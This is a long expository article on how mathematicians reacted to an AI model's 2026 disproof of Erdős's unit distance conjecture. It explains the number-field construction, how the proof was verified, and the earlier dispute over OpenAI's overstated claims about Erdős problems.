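# Mathematicians' reactions to the AI disproof of the unit distance conjecture

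## The problem, the disproof and how it was checked

The unit distance problem in discrete geometry is to find the largest possible number of pairs exactly distance 1 apart among n points in the plane. The mathematician Paul Erdős raised it in 1946 and conjectured that this number grows only barely faster than n. Most specialists came to agree with him. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026), the company behind ChatGPT, announced that one of its unreleased models had found a disproof.

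Nine mathematicians from outside OpenAI read the proof before it was made public. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a shorter version of the argument and a signed comment from each author. OpenAI released this companion paper with its announcement, and blog posts, interviews and new theorems followed. Much of what mathematicians said depends on details of the mathematics, especially how close the new construction is to Erdős's own and how far its tools are from geometry.

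### Erdős's grid and the bounds

Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* introduced the problem with nine dots. With neighbours an inch apart, a row of nine has 8 pairs at a distance of one inch, and a three-by-three square has 12. A row of n points has n − 1 pairs one unit apart, while a large square grid has about 2n, because a point away from the edge has four nearest neighbours and each pair is shared by two points.

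Erdős got more pairs from the same grid by counting points that are a longer distance apart. A step of a units across and b units up has length 5 whenever a² + b² = 25, and 25 is both 0 + 25 and 9 + 16. With the different signs and orders, this gives 12 whole-number steps, four like (5, 0) and eight like (3, 4). A point well inside the grid therefore has 12 partners at distance 5, which makes about 6n pairs instead of 2n. Shrinking the grid by a factor of 5 puts all these pairs at distance 1.

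Longer steps lose some of this gain because more of them lead out of the grid near its edges. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's math breakthrough played to AI's strengths* gives the exact counts for a grid of 16 by 16 points. Steps of length 5 produce 976 pairs there, against 480 for steps of length 1. Steps of length √65 produce only 912, although there are 16 different ones (65 is both 1 + 64 and 16 + 49). In a large enough grid, √65 would produce more pairs than 5. The best length has many whole-number steps and is still short compared with the grid.

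Only primes that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4 (5, 13, 17, 29 and so on) increase the number of steps. If the squared length is a product of t different primes of this kind, there are 4 × 2^t steps, so 5 × 13 gives 16 and 5 × 13 × 17 gives 32. Each new prime doubles the number of steps but is larger than the last, and the product must stay below roughly n for the steps to fit, so there is room for at most about log n/log log n primes. The number of unit pairs is then n^(1+C/log log n), where the constant C is about log 2, or 0.69, in this version of the count. *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Solution to the Unit Distance Problem*, OpenAI's edited account of the model's working, opens with the same estimate.

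This was Erdős's lower bound, a number of pairs that some arrangement is known to reach. The term log log n goes to infinity slowly (it is about 2.6 for a million points and 5.4 for 10^100), so the exponent falls slowly towards 1. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, meaning that the maximum is at most n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) is a quantity that shrinks to zero as n grows.

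An upper bound is a number of pairs that no arrangement can exceed. Erdős obtained a bound of n^(3/2) from the fact that two different circles of radius 1 meet in at most two points, so no two points can both be at distance 1 from the same three points. Joel Spencer, Endre Szemerédi and William Trotter lowered the bound to n^(4/3) in 1984. Later work has improved only the constant factor, according to *Erdős unit distance exponent*, a page on the mathematician Terence Tao's site. Before May 2026, the true exponent could therefore have been anything from 1 to 4/3, and nearly everyone who worked on the problem thought it was 1. Refuting the conjecture meant showing that, for some fixed δ > 0, there are infinitely many n for which n points can have n^(1+δ) unit pairs.

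### The new construction

The disproof starts from a second description of Erdős's grid. In the complex plane, the point a across and b up is the number a + bi. The grid points are then the Gaussian integers, and the distance between two of them is the absolute value of their difference. Among the Gaussian integers, 5 is no longer prime, since 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i). Multiplying two factors from this pair, with repeats allowed, gives steps of length 5: (2 + i)² = 3 + 4i, (2 + i)(2 − i) = 5 and (2 − i)² = 3 − 4i. Multiplying each of these by 1, i, −1 or −i gives the 12 steps again.

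Shrinking the grid by a factor of 5 turns the step 3 + 4i into (3 + 4i)/5, which equals (2 + i)/(2 − i). A number divided by its conjugate, its mirror image in the real axis, always has absolute value 1. Unit steps in this sense come from factorisation, and more ways to split prime factors between a number and its conjugate give more unit steps.

Erdős brought in more primes as n grew, whereas the model kept the primes fixed and changed the number system. A number field is formed by adding roots of polynomials to the rational numbers, and its degree measures how much larger it is than the rationals. Adding i, for instance, gives a field of degree 2. In a field L of degree f, an ordinary prime can break into as many as f different factors, and it splits completely if it breaks into all f. Let K be the field formed by adding i to L. If a prime splits completely in L and, as before, leaves remainder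 1 on division by 4, each of its f factors breaks into a conjugate pair in K. With t such primes there are tf pairs, and 2^(tf) ways of picking one member from each, so the number of choices grows exponentially with f without any new primes.

The first loss arises because, in most number fields, these factors are ideals rather than numbers. Ideals are certain sets of numbers that restore unique factorisation where ordinary numbers lack it. They fall into h(K) classes, where h(K) is a finite number called the class number, and the quotient of two ideals corresponds to a number only when both are in the same class. By the pigeonhole principle, at least 2^(tf)/h(K) of the 2^(tf) selections land in one class. Comparing each of these with one fixed member of that class yields a number α, and α divided by its conjugate is a unit step, so there are at least 2^(tf)/h(K) unit steps. Lemma 2.2 of the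 companion paper is a slightly more general version of this argument, in which a factor may occur several times. All the steps can share one fixed denominator D, because only a fixed set of primes appears in them.

The proof next needs a set of points for the steps to connect. For the Gaussian integers, a square patch of the grid works. This fails for a field of higher degree, because any disc in the plane contains infinitely many of the field's integers. But a field has several embeddings, or ways of placing it inside the complex numbers that preserve its arithmetic. For example, √2 can go to 1.414… or to −1.414…. The field K has f embeddings, counting each conjugate pair once. Listing an element's f values gives a point in a space with f complex coordinates, where the elements with denominator D form a lattice with a minimum gap between points. The proof takes the lattice points in a bounded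 window, meaning those whose coordinates all have absolute value at most R, and keeps only the first coordinate of each. The window may first need to be shifted relative to the lattice, and an averaging argument shows that a good position exists. The result is a finite set in the plane. No two lattice points land in the same place, since an element that is zero under one embedding is zero.

This works only if the unit steps are also small in the coordinates that the plane does not show. A step with absolute value 1 in the first coordinate and a million in the second would carry nearly every point out of the window. The choice of field prevents this. Every embedding of L takes only real values, so conjugation means the same thing under every embedding of K. An element with absolute value 1 in one coordinate therefore has absolute value 1 in all of them, and a step moves a point by exactly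 1 in each coordinate. On average, a share ρ^f of the points stays in the window after a step, where ρ can be made as close to 1 as one likes by taking R large.

Every quantity in the count is now a constant raised to the power f:

- There are at least 2^(tf)/h(K) unit steps, and for the fields in question h(K) is at most H^f, with H fixed.
- The edge of the window costs a factor of ρ^f.
- The total number of points is at most e^(Bf), with B fixed.

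If 2^t is larger than H, one can choose R so that the average point has at least c^f partners for some c > 1. The number of points is at most e^(Bf), so c^f is at least a fixed positive power of that number, which the conjecture rules out. Lemma 2.1 of the companion paper states the count for any suitable lattice in f complex dimensions. Suppose the lattice has at least u^f vectors whose coordinates all have absolute value 1, and let v measure how thinly its points are spread relative to their smallest gap. If u exceeds 36v/π, and u, v and the gap stay fixed while f grows, the projected window has more unit pairs than Erdős thought possible.

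It remains to show that there are fields of arbitrarily large degree in which the chosen primes all split completely and H stays fixed. H stays fixed if the fields have bounded root discriminant, a measure of a field's complexity relative to its degree. The root discriminant stays bounded along a class field tower, which is a chain of fields, each an extension of the one before. Some towers stop after finitely many steps, but Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich showed in 1964 that a tower is infinite if its symmetry group can be described by d generators with at most d²/4 relations between them. Making a prime split completely adds relations, so this limit restricts how many primes can be chosen.

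In the AI proof, the tower is built on a cubic field constructed from ℓ auxiliary primes. The tower's group has at least ℓ − 1 generators and hardly more relations than generators. The number of relations allowed is quadratic in the number of generators, so about ℓ²/100 primes can be made to split. The logarithm of H grows only like ℓ log ℓ, so 2^t exceeds H for large ℓ, which completes the proof.

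Alon and colleagues found this more subtle than necessary. Following an idea of the Princeton mathematician Will Sawin, they use a single split prime, 101, and let each of its factors occur up to k times, which gives k + 1 choices per pair instead of the AI proof's 2. They can then build the tower from only the primes 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17. Its group has 5 generators and at most 6 relations, just within the limit of 6.25.

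The AI proof gives no explicit exponent. Its last line defines δ using constants that depend on an ℓ described only as large, and on primes that a density theorem shows exist but does not identify. The figure 1 + 6.24 × 10^(−38), which some commentators credit to the model, comes from the nine-author companion paper, as the computer scientist Bill Gasarch correctly notes in Computational Complexity's *Two Erdős Problems on Points in the Plane and AI* (2026). The figure does not measure the method's strength, because the companion paper uses the smallest k that satisfies its inequality, about 7.6 × 10^17, so the gain exceeds the losses by only about one part in 10^18. Doubling k in the same formula would raise the exponent's excess over 1 to about 2 × 10^(−20). Sawin (2026) optimised every step in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*, submitted on the day of the announcement,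 and reached an exponent of 1.014. The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed* translates this as about one percent more pairs with each doubling of n.

The new sets' advantage would not show in a drawing. Understanding AI drew a set of 1,345 points made in a similar way, and it has 5,916 unit pairs, whereas a square grid of 1,296 points has 7,632. By the formula for Erdős's grid, the grid's exponent is still about 1.13 at 10^100 points. The new sets eventually overtake the grid because its exponent keeps falling toward 1, while theirs stays above a fixed number greater than 1. The conjecture concerns only what happens as the number of points grows without limit.

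### From the prompt to the announcement

OpenAI says the proof came from a new general-purpose reasoning model, and that it had not trained the model specifically for mathematics, built a search procedure around it or directed it at this problem in particular. The company was testing the model on a collection of Erdős problems to see whether advanced models can contribute to research. Such tests had become common. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes how mathematician Thomas Bloom's website of Erdős problems became an informal benchmark for AI companies during 2026.

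OpenAI's *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances*, the write-up of the AI proof, describes how the proof was produced and checked. An AI had written the prompt, which defined the problem, demanded a complete proof or disproof and ruled out partial progress. The prompt did not indicate which answer was right or mention number fields. It asked about a sharper form of the conjecture, with n^(1+C/log log n) as the upper bound. Refuting that form would not necessarily refute the weaker claim n^(1+o(1)), but a fixed gain in the exponent refutes both. An automated grading system reported high confidence that the model's answer was correct before people at OpenAI studied it. They checked and rewrote it with the help of AI and sent a draft to outside mathematicians. Alon and colleagues add that the model produced the mathematics "in one shot" and that people then improved the exposition by working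 with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

On this basis OpenAI claimed that AI had for the first time autonomously solved a prominent open problem central to a subfield of mathematics. Gasarch reports that the AI critic Gary Marcus disputed that the AI had worked autonomously, arguing that the proof was AI-assisted rather than AI-generated. Gasarch thought the question was hard and sided with the nine authors. Some of his readers suspected that OpenAI had tried many prompts and adjusted the system until one attempt succeeded.

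The best evidence for OpenAI's description is the model's final answer, which the write-up reprints word for word. It runs to about three pages and contains the whole argument, from the cubic field to the final exponent, so the proof was not something people added afterwards. It is harder to tell how much effort preceded that answer, because the announcement gives neither the number of problems in the collection nor the number on which the model failed. After the proof had passed its checks, OpenAI measured how often its models solve the problem with different amounts of computation. By Understanding AI's reading of the resulting chart, the internal model succeeds about half the time with the most computation, so the success was not a fluke, though a single attempt could easily have failed. "Autonomous" is a fair description of the work between prompt and answer, but people built the model,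 chose the list of problems and decided what to do with the result.

Accounts differ on who put the question to the model. Gasarch writes that Lijie Chen used the internal model and that Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney verified the answer. Ngo (2026), in *OpenAI chatbot solves 80-year-old math problem, drawing praise from experts*, writes that Sawhney and Sellke asked the model themselves. But Ngo draws on a Scientific American article that attributes the question only to "the OpenAI team" and quotes Sawhney and Sellke about the result, which may be why Ngo credits them with asking it. A notice from Harvard Statistics (2026) identifies Sellke only as a member of the team. Chen most probably ran the model, since Gasarch's account is more specific and agrees with the companion paper, which names Sellke and Sawhney as the people who asked for outside checks. Nature's *AI cracks 80-year-old mathematics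 challenge* (2026) mentions "a single prompt from mathematicians" at the company, but an AI wrote the text of that prompt.

The write-up lists "OpenAI" as its only author. Gasarch suggested that Chen, Sellke and Sawhney should perhaps have signed it. Someone replied that it was inappropriate to single out people "at the end of the funnel" when so many had contributed to the model. Gasarch took the reply to be from Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics.

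Accounts also differ on which model produced the disproof. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*, credited GPT5.5Pro, but OpenAI consistently refers to an internal model. Soon after the announcement, Xiao Ma, a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Michigan, got the generally available GPT-5.5 to disprove the conjecture with a small hint, Understanding AI reports.

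The whole episode took about two weeks. Scientific American reported on 21 May that the successful run had happened two weeks earlier, or around 7 May. That is consistent with the companion paper's bibliography, which records a visit to Bloom's page on the problem on 9 May.

### The nine outside readers

OpenAI had to withdraw a claim about Erdős problems in 2025, so it had a particular reason to seek outside confirmation. It approached people privately. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto recalls in the companion paper that Sellke and Sawhney asked him to check the proof because he knew the Golod–Shafarevich construction. He soon convinced himself that it was correct. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist who works at Cambridge and the Collège de France, first heard of the result from Bubeck on a video call. He and the other authors received an email the next morning.

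The group combined two kinds of expertise that are seldom found together. Noga Alon of Princeton, Bloom and Gowers are combinatorialists familiar with problems of Erdős's type, while Litt, Sawin, Arul Shankar, Jacob Tsimerman, Victor Wang and Melanie Matchett Wood know the number theory. Gowers wrote that he lacked the background in algebraic number theory to assess the proof in detail, and Shankar and Wood had never come across the problem before. Few of the nine had the long experience needed to judge both the difficulty of the problem and the quality of the solution, which matters when one of them calls the result surprising or the proof natural.

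Besides reading the proof, they rebuilt the argument with one prime in place of many, which gave a second proof that does not depend on the details of the first. It takes a few pages and assumes a graduate course or two in algebraic number theory. Wang remarked that verification went smoothly for this reason, and that people might have been less willing to check the details of a longer proof. The theorem also exists as a formal problem, *Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is false*, in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The formal problem states the theorem but does not prove it, and in May the case for the result rested on the human readers and their second proof.

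The mathematicians had less to go on when they wrote about how the model had worked. Scientific American reported that no outside expert had seen the original output, only an edited version of the train of thought. The write-up reprints the final answer, so the missing part is the raw chain of thought, which by the magazine's account filled hundreds of pages. In its place, OpenAI released a document labelled a "rewritten summary". In it the model tries one arrangement after another and drops each. Points built like the corners of a high-dimensional cube yield only about n log n pairs, and roots of unity do no better than the grid. Dense examples from finite arithmetic do not carry over to real distances. The remark that number fields "deserve a closer look" appears after several pages of these attempts.

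Shankar inferred from the summary that the model had spent most of its effort looking for a counterexample, and he took this as a sign of good intuition, a willingness to try long shots or a taste for constructions. Gowers looked for signs that the model searches less efficiently than people do and saw no obvious ones. Both inferences are less certain than the verdict on the proof, because cutting hundreds of pages to a readable length meant choosing which dead ends to keep, and the summary may not give each approach the same share of space as the original.

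According to Scientific American, OpenAI solicited the comments but was not directly involved in writing them. The text supports this to some extent, since several authors include complaints and warnings that a publicity department would not have wanted. The acknowledgements list funding from research councils and foundations, but not from OpenAI. Still, the company chose whom to ask, and it quoted the most favourable lines in its announcement. In July 2026, on the day he received the Fields Medal, Tsimerman, one of the nine authors, announced that he was leaving academia for a job at OpenAI, Quanta Magazine reported.

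## The surprise of combinatorialists Noga Alon, Misha Rudnev and Svante Linusson

Noga Alon had heard Erdős bring up the unit distance problem in several lectures. In his signed comment in the companion paper by Alon and colleagues, Alon calls it arguably the best known problem in discrete geometry. In his view, every mathematician in combinatorial geometry has thought about it, as have many in other areas. He calls the solution an outstanding achievement and its use of algebraic number theory elegant and clever. He was surprised that the right answer is not n^(1+o(1)).

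Misha Rudnev of the University of Bristol, who works on related distance problems, had not expected to see this one solved in his lifetime. Svante Linusson, a combinatorialist at KTH in Stockholm, said he was in shock. Gil Kalai of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem titled his blog post "Amazing: Erdős' Unit Distance Problem was Disproved!" *Hey ChatGPT, Prove Me a Conjecture!* (Samvelyan, 2026) recommends the post for its discussion and further references.

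Short remarks like these can conflate surprise that the conjecture is false with surprise that an AI model disproved it. The first would have startled specialists whoever had found the disproof. Kalai's title mentions only the mathematics. Rudnev's remark fits either surprise, since someone may expect no solution for decades simply because they think a proof is out of reach. Alon expresses both in turn. How surprising it should have been that the conjecture is false depends on how good the evidence for it was, which has nothing to do with AI.

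### Why specialists believed the conjecture

The plainest evidence for the conjecture was that nobody had found a better construction than Erdős's grid in 80 years. Bloom writes in the companion paper that Erdős consistently believed the conjecture and no doubt took encouragement as the decades went by. But Bloom also thinks that most of the effort went into proving the upper bound, and that little serious time was spent trying to disprove the conjecture. If so, nobody had found a better construction partly because mathematicians believed the conjecture and seldom looked for one.

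Anyone who did look for a counterexample met with discouragement. The natural first step is to replace the Gaussian integers by the integers of some other fixed number field, and then to take larger and larger sets of points. Will Sawin worked out what happens. The useful primes up to a limit X number about X/(2 log X), and each of them doubles the number of unit steps, while the number of points needed grows exponentially in X. This is Erdős's bound again, whichever field one starts from, so nothing in the calculation suggests that changing the field would help. (Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, had tried a different family of fields and got nowhere.)

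More evidence came from a problem in the same 1946 paper, the distinct distances problem, which asks how few different distances n points can have between them. The number is at least about √(n/2). If P and Q are two of the points, and the others lie at s different distances from P and t from Q, then each of the others lies where one of s circles around P meets one of t circles around Q. Two such circles meet in at most two points, so n − 2 is at most 2st, and s or t must be at least √((n − 2)/2). A square grid has only about n/√(log n) different distances, because every squared distance is a sum of two squares, and such sums slowly become rarer among the whole numbers.

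Gasarch, writing in Computational Complexity, contrasts the histories of the two problems. A long run of papers on distinct distances, each with new ideas, kept raising the lower bound. By 2005 specialists had noticed that the existing techniques could never get past n^(8/9). In 2011 Larry Guth and Nets Katz used new techniques to prove that n points always have at least a constant times n/log n distinct distances, within a factor of √(log n) of the grid's count. Gasarch adds that they did it without computer assistance, and that a year before writing this he would not have thought that worth emphasising. Unit distances also attracted many papers, but the bounds hardly moved.

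Counting pairs links the two problems. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs among n points, so if they have only m different distances, some distance must occur at least n(n − 1)/(2m) times. Rescaling the set makes that distance equal to 1. If no distance can occur more than n^(1+o(1)) times, as Erdős conjectured, then there must be at least n^(1−o(1)) different distances. Guth and Katz had therefore proved a consequence of the unit distance conjecture. Gowers admits he was convinced that somebody would probably prove the conjecture itself in the end, because this consequence was now a theorem and there was no obvious counterexample. It never occurred to him to try to disprove it, and he believes his view was common.

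The implication goes only one way, however. Guth and Katz proved that n points determine at least n/log n distances, up to a constant, so the n(n − 1)/2 pairs average at most about n log n per distance. The unit distance conjecture is about the most frequent distance, which can occur far more often than the average. Even with Sawin's exponent of 1.014, the pairs at unit distance are a vanishing share of all pairs, and the rest can have nearly n different distances, so the new sets don't contradict Guth and Katz's theorem.

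The most recent evidence came from changing what "distance" means. A norm is a rule for measuring length. In the plane, it is determined by its unit ball, the set of vectors of length at most 1, which can be any convex shape symmetric about the origin. For ordinary length, the unit ball is a disc. If the unit ball is a polygon, n points can easily form about n²/4 pairs at distance 1. Half the points go on a short segment parallel to one side of the polygon, and the other half go on a copy of that segment, shifted by the vector from the origin to the middle of that side. Every point in one half is then at distance 1 from every point in the other.

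Nothing like this is possible for most norms. Jiří Matoušek proved in 2011 that for most norms in the plane the number of unit pairs is at most a constant times n log n log log n. Alon, Matija Bucić and Lisa Sauermann later lowered this to n log₂ n, with a similar bound in every dimension. The bound cannot be much lower, because the cube-like sets that the model tried and dropped exist for every norm. Such a set consists of the n = 2^k sums of subsets of k unit vectors in general directions. Each point is at distance 1 from k others, which makes ½ n log₂ n pairs. Since n log₂ n is well within n^(1+o(1)), typical norms satisfy Erdős's conjecture. The notes to the formal problem in Lean cite this theorem as part of the reason people believed the conjecture for ordinary distance.

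If so, Alon had helped to strengthen the belief whose failure surprised him. But the belief was much older than these theorems, and they supported it less than they seemed to. "Most" here means that the exceptional norms form what topologists call a meagre set, as the rational numbers do among the real numbers. Yet because polygons approximate every convex shape, there are exceptional norms arbitrarily close to every norm, with a quadratic number of unit pairs.

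Ordinary distance was already known to be an exception. Erdős's 1946 grid has n^(1+C/log log n) unit pairs, which exceeds n log₂ n for large n. A grid of 10^100 points has more than 10^13 unit pairs per point, whereas a typical norm allows at most 332. The only question left open was how exceptional ordinary distance is, and a theorem about typical norms could not settle it.

Euclidean distance differs from a typical norm in how unit steps combine. A small set with many unit pairs needs many different unit steps that lead back to the same points, so the steps must satisfy many relations. Such relations are scarce in a typical norm, because a slight dent in the edge of the unit ball is enough to destroy any one of them. The circle has infinitely many, because the product of two complex numbers of absolute value 1 also has absolute value 1. Victor Wang, another of the nine authors, writes that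 he has only now begun to appreciate the role of number theory for special norms like the Euclidean one.

Specialists also knew of a norm with a curved unit ball that breaks Erdős's bound by a wide margin. In Pavel Valtr's example, the unit ball is the region between the parabolas y = 1 − x² and y = x² − 1. For every whole number i from −k to k, the vector (i/k, 1 − i²/k²) ends on the upper parabola and so has length 1. All these vectors fit a grid with spacing 1/k across and 1/k² up. A patch of fixed size contains n ≈ k³ points of this grid, and a typical point has about k others at distance 1, which gives about n^(4/3) such pairs. A proof of the conjecture would therefore have had to use some property of the circle that not all curved unit balls share.

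Alon had pointed to the right area in remarking that problems of this kind are closely connected to deep questions in number theory and real algebraic geometry, because they concern the common roots of sets of polynomials. Requiring two points to be at distance 1 gives a polynomial equation in their coordinates, and a set with many unit pairs solves many such equations at once. If equations of this kind have a real solution, they also have one in algebraic numbers, so the best possible set of n points can always have its coordinates in some number field, perhaps one of enormous degree. The companion paper finds a similar thought in the model's working, where the degree becomes "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples". At least one leading specialist therefore already knew of the connection, and the model added the step of looking there for a counterexample.

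### Surprise at the machine

Alon was also surprised that an AI found the answer. He writes that it did what many excellent researchers had tried and failed to do. The AI did settle the problem, but if Bloom is right about where the effort went, most of those researchers were trying to prove the conjecture, which is false, so no amount of skill would have helped. It is fairer to compare the AI with the few who had looked for a counterexample, though that comparison rests on far fewer attempts.

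A brief experiment with ChatGPT Pro 5.5 had already led Alon to think that such tools could change mathematical research dramatically. The disproof convinced him that the full potential impact of this change is hard to overestimate. One theorem and a short trial are limited evidence for so large a claim, though he was writing about potential and gave no date.

Gasarch was impressed but less enthusiastic. He said that all the ideas for the solution already existed, although the right combination was hard to find and algebraic number theory is not a standard tool in combinatorial geometry. Like Gowers, who used Guth and Katz's proof as his yardstick, he also thought a counterexample seemed less impressive than a proof of the conjecture would have been. Gasarch would have liked to know whether OpenAI's model could have proved Guth and Katz's theorem, but a fair test is no longer possible because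 a model could find the proof in the literature. He suggested that OpenAI try to improve Guth and Katz's bound instead. That would test the second surprise better than another counterexample would, because the known grid limits any improvement to a factor of √(log n) and Guth and Katz already needed new techniques to reach their bound.

How much of the surprise should be about the AI also depends on Gasarch's question, "AI-generated or AI-assisted?" He chose AI-generated, but allowed that there may be a continuum between the two. One of his readers saw no sign that OpenAI had kept rewriting the prompt, but assumed the company had tried other open problems and was reporting its most notable success. The proof could still be entirely the model's own, but a success picked from many attempts is weaker evidence of what the model can usually do, which matters for a forecast like Alon's.

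Gasarch seems to care less than the combinatorialists about either surprise. His July post on Computational Complexity, *Would Erdos have been happy with the resolution of the Erdos Unit Distance Problem?* (2026), is about a different Erdős conjecture despite its title. In it he writes that when someone settles a question, he mainly wants to know whether he can understand the proof and whether it is interesting. He had found the final version of the disproof readable, though many people had feared that AI proofs would not be. In May he worried that people might eventually lose the ability, or at least the patience, to find proofs themselves. Outcomes matter most in medicine, so nobody would mind if an AI found a better cancer treatment, but understanding also matters in mathematics, and he doubted whether reading an AI's proof gives the same understanding as coming up with it.

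He also allowed that little might change. The combination of a counterexample, an interesting conjecture and already known mathematics might be a "perfect storm" not seen again for a while. But by 3 August, Quanta Magazine was reporting that AI had solved multiple Erdős problems, and that mathematicians were trying to learn from these cases how AI might change the rest of mathematics.

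## Thomas Bloom, a critic of OpenAI's earlier claims, on this one

Thomas Bloom, one of nine co-authors on the companion paper, had publicly corrected OpenAI seven months before the disproof. He works at the University of Manchester on arithmetic combinatorics, a field that combines number theory and combinatorics. According to Quanta Magazine, he began collecting Erdős's problems in early 2023 for his own use, because he struggled to keep track of which were still open. He put them on a website, erdosproblems.com, hoping that modern techniques would clear away the obscure ones and leave "a core of interesting, difficult problems". By the end of October 2025 the site listed 1,105 problems, 685 of them as open.

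### The claim of October 2025

One evening that October, Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, came across problem 339 on the site and thought it looked too easy to be open. He asked ChatGPT, which pointed him to a paper with the solution. He contacted Mark Sellke, who had recently gone on leave from academia to work at OpenAI, and together they found published solutions to nine more problems (Howlett, 2026, *AI uncovers solutions to Erdős problems, moving closer to transforming math*). In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Sawhney and Sellke also report finding published partial results on ten other problems and a misprint in the statement of one more.

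Sellke described the ten problems as "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then wrote that GPT-5 had "just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and that all of them had been open for decades. Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had only found references that he did not know about. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reprints the exchange. On Bloom's site, "open" means only "I personally am unaware of a paper which solves it" (quoted in Ha, 2025, *OpenAI's 'embarrassing' math*). Weil deleted his post, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the affair embarrassing.

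Sawhney had learned from ChatGPT that there was a reference, and it was Weil who presented the solutions as new. Some critics went too far by blaming the model. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that it had scraped answers off the internet and "regurgitated them as its own". Bloom objected to how Weil had described the search, which was itself useful because mathematicians had been wasting effort on problems that already had solutions.

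Bloom's praise in May carries more weight because he had already contradicted the company in public. He was also well placed to notice if OpenAI had repeated its mistake, since he had followed the literature on the unit distance problem for years and lists it as number 90 on his site, with 14 references.

### The Top 10 list and the prize

Howlett reports that by February 2026, AI tools had helped change the status of about 100 Erdős problems to "solved", mostly by finding old papers. Language models had also produced a few new proofs, all of minor results. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told Howlett that most Erdős problems are individual questions whose solutions need not have broader implications. Others went much further and decided that all of Erdős's problems were trivial, and open only because nobody had tried to solve them.

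Bloom wrote his "Top 10 Erdős Problems", posted on 16 April 2026, to answer this second view. The title was somewhat tongue in cheek, but he argued seriously that mathematicians have studied many of these problems intensively for decades and developed deep techniques in the process. The unit distance problem was the only one he chose from discrete geometry. He had considered the distinct distances problem, but Guth and Katz had almost completely solved it, so unit distances was a better example of a natural question that remained unsolved.

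Bloom expected AI to eventually make some progress on at least a couple of the ten problems, but not "just one month later". OpenAI's successful run came only about three weeks after the post. Because he had singled out the problem before any AI solved it, nobody can suspect him of inflating its importance to suit the result.

Bloom uses Erdős's prizes as a rough measure of how much each problem interested Erdős. Erdős first offered money for this one in 1982, $300 for a proof or disproof of the upper bound n^(1+o(1)). The $500 prize seems to have first appeared in print in 1995, again for either answer. Bloom concludes that the AI has unambiguously solved "a $500 Erdős problem". The increase from $300 is weak evidence that Erdős had come to value the problem more, because US inflation alone would have raised the prize to about $475. His prizes ran from $10 into the thousands, so a $500 problem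 was one he took seriously, but not one of his most expensive.

Erdős also wrote that the upper bound would be "very difficult to prove". Bloom wonders whether this reflected doubt, since Erdős had by then seen many surprising constructions that he had missed. It may have, though mathematicians often call a conjecture hard to prove without doubting it.

### Surprise in three stages

Bloom writes that a proof of the conjecture would have been "truly incredible". He was still very surprised by the news, but slightly less so once he learnt that the model had found a counterexample, and even less so when he saw the construction. He says that, in hindsight, it is a natural but highly non-trivial generalisation of Erdős's grid.

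The word "generalisation" is accurate. Alon and colleagues point out that their counting lemma produces Erdős's grid when the number field is that of the Gaussian integers. They also restate the new result in Erdős's terms. He needed a number that is a sum of two squares in many ways, and the new construction requires the same, except that the squares may come from a larger number system. Among the whole numbers, for example, 4 is a sum of two squares only as 4 + 0, which gives four steps of length 2. If √2 counts as an integer too, 4 is also (√2)² + (√2)², which brings the total to eight.

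In a suitable tower of fields, the number of ways to write a fixed whole number as a sum of two squares grows exponentially with the degree of the field. The companion paper credits the AI with the new idea of letting the degree grow.

Bloom's last reason for being less surprised therefore depends heavily on hindsight. Before May, the natural generalisation was to try one new field, but according to Sawin's calculation this only gives Erdős's bound again. The construction looks natural now because readers know that the fields should change as the number of points grows.

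### Four conditions for finding it

Bloom argues that even if the construction is natural, nobody found it in 80 years because, to find it, a good mathematician would have had to meet four conditions at once.

The mathematician would have had to spend significant time on the unit distance problem. Alon believes that everyone in combinatorial geometry has thought about it, but that is much less than working on it for months, and many number theorists had never worked on it at all.

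They would also have had to try seriously to disprove the conjecture, even though Erdős had repeatedly said he believed it. The prize did not discourage this, since it was the same for a disproof as for a proof.

Someone who had decided to look for a counterexample would then have had to believe that other number fields were worth exploring, and to keep at it for a long time. Bloom refers readers to his co-authors Will Sawin and Jacob Tsimerman for how someone might start on this approach and dismiss it, thinking "this can never work".

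The last requirement is knowing class field theory well enough to see that existing theorems supply the towers of fields the construction needs. A specialist would recognise this quickly. The companion paper describes such consequences of the Golod–Shafarevich theorem as widely used, and Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna had already constructed towers in which infinitely many primes split. Hendrik Lenstra had used class field towers to build error-correcting codes, and others had used the towers to pack spheres.

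None of the four conditions is very rare, but they seldom occur together. People who knew the towers mostly worked on other problems, and people who worked on unit distances mostly did not know the towers. This makes the combination less likely than one would expect from treating each condition as a separate matter of luck. (Daniel Litt and Melanie Matchett Wood, who are also among the nine, have their own explanations.)

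Bloom wrote the list after seeing the answer, and one can break almost any theorem into steps that somebody would have had to take. A different counterexample might have required different knowledge. The list explains well why people missed this construction, but it cannot measure how hard the problem was.

Bloom writes that "the AI met all of these criteria." OpenAI's procedure at least partly met the first two for the model. People had put the problem into the collection, so the model was bound to spend time on it, and the prompt asked for a proof or a disproof without favouring either. A human mathematician has to make both choices alone, against the opinion of colleagues and with other work waiting. The model still had to pursue a disproof seriously, try number fields after other ideas had failed and recognise that the towers would work.

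Bloom attributes this to a combination of "superhuman levels of patience" and familiarity with a vast range of technical machinery. That familiarity is related to what Sawhney had found useful in October, when ChatGPT located papers that answered the questions he gave it. In May, no paper contained the solution to the original problem, and the model drew on theorems from another field to answer a question it had arrived at itself.

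### What the proof taught, and what people added

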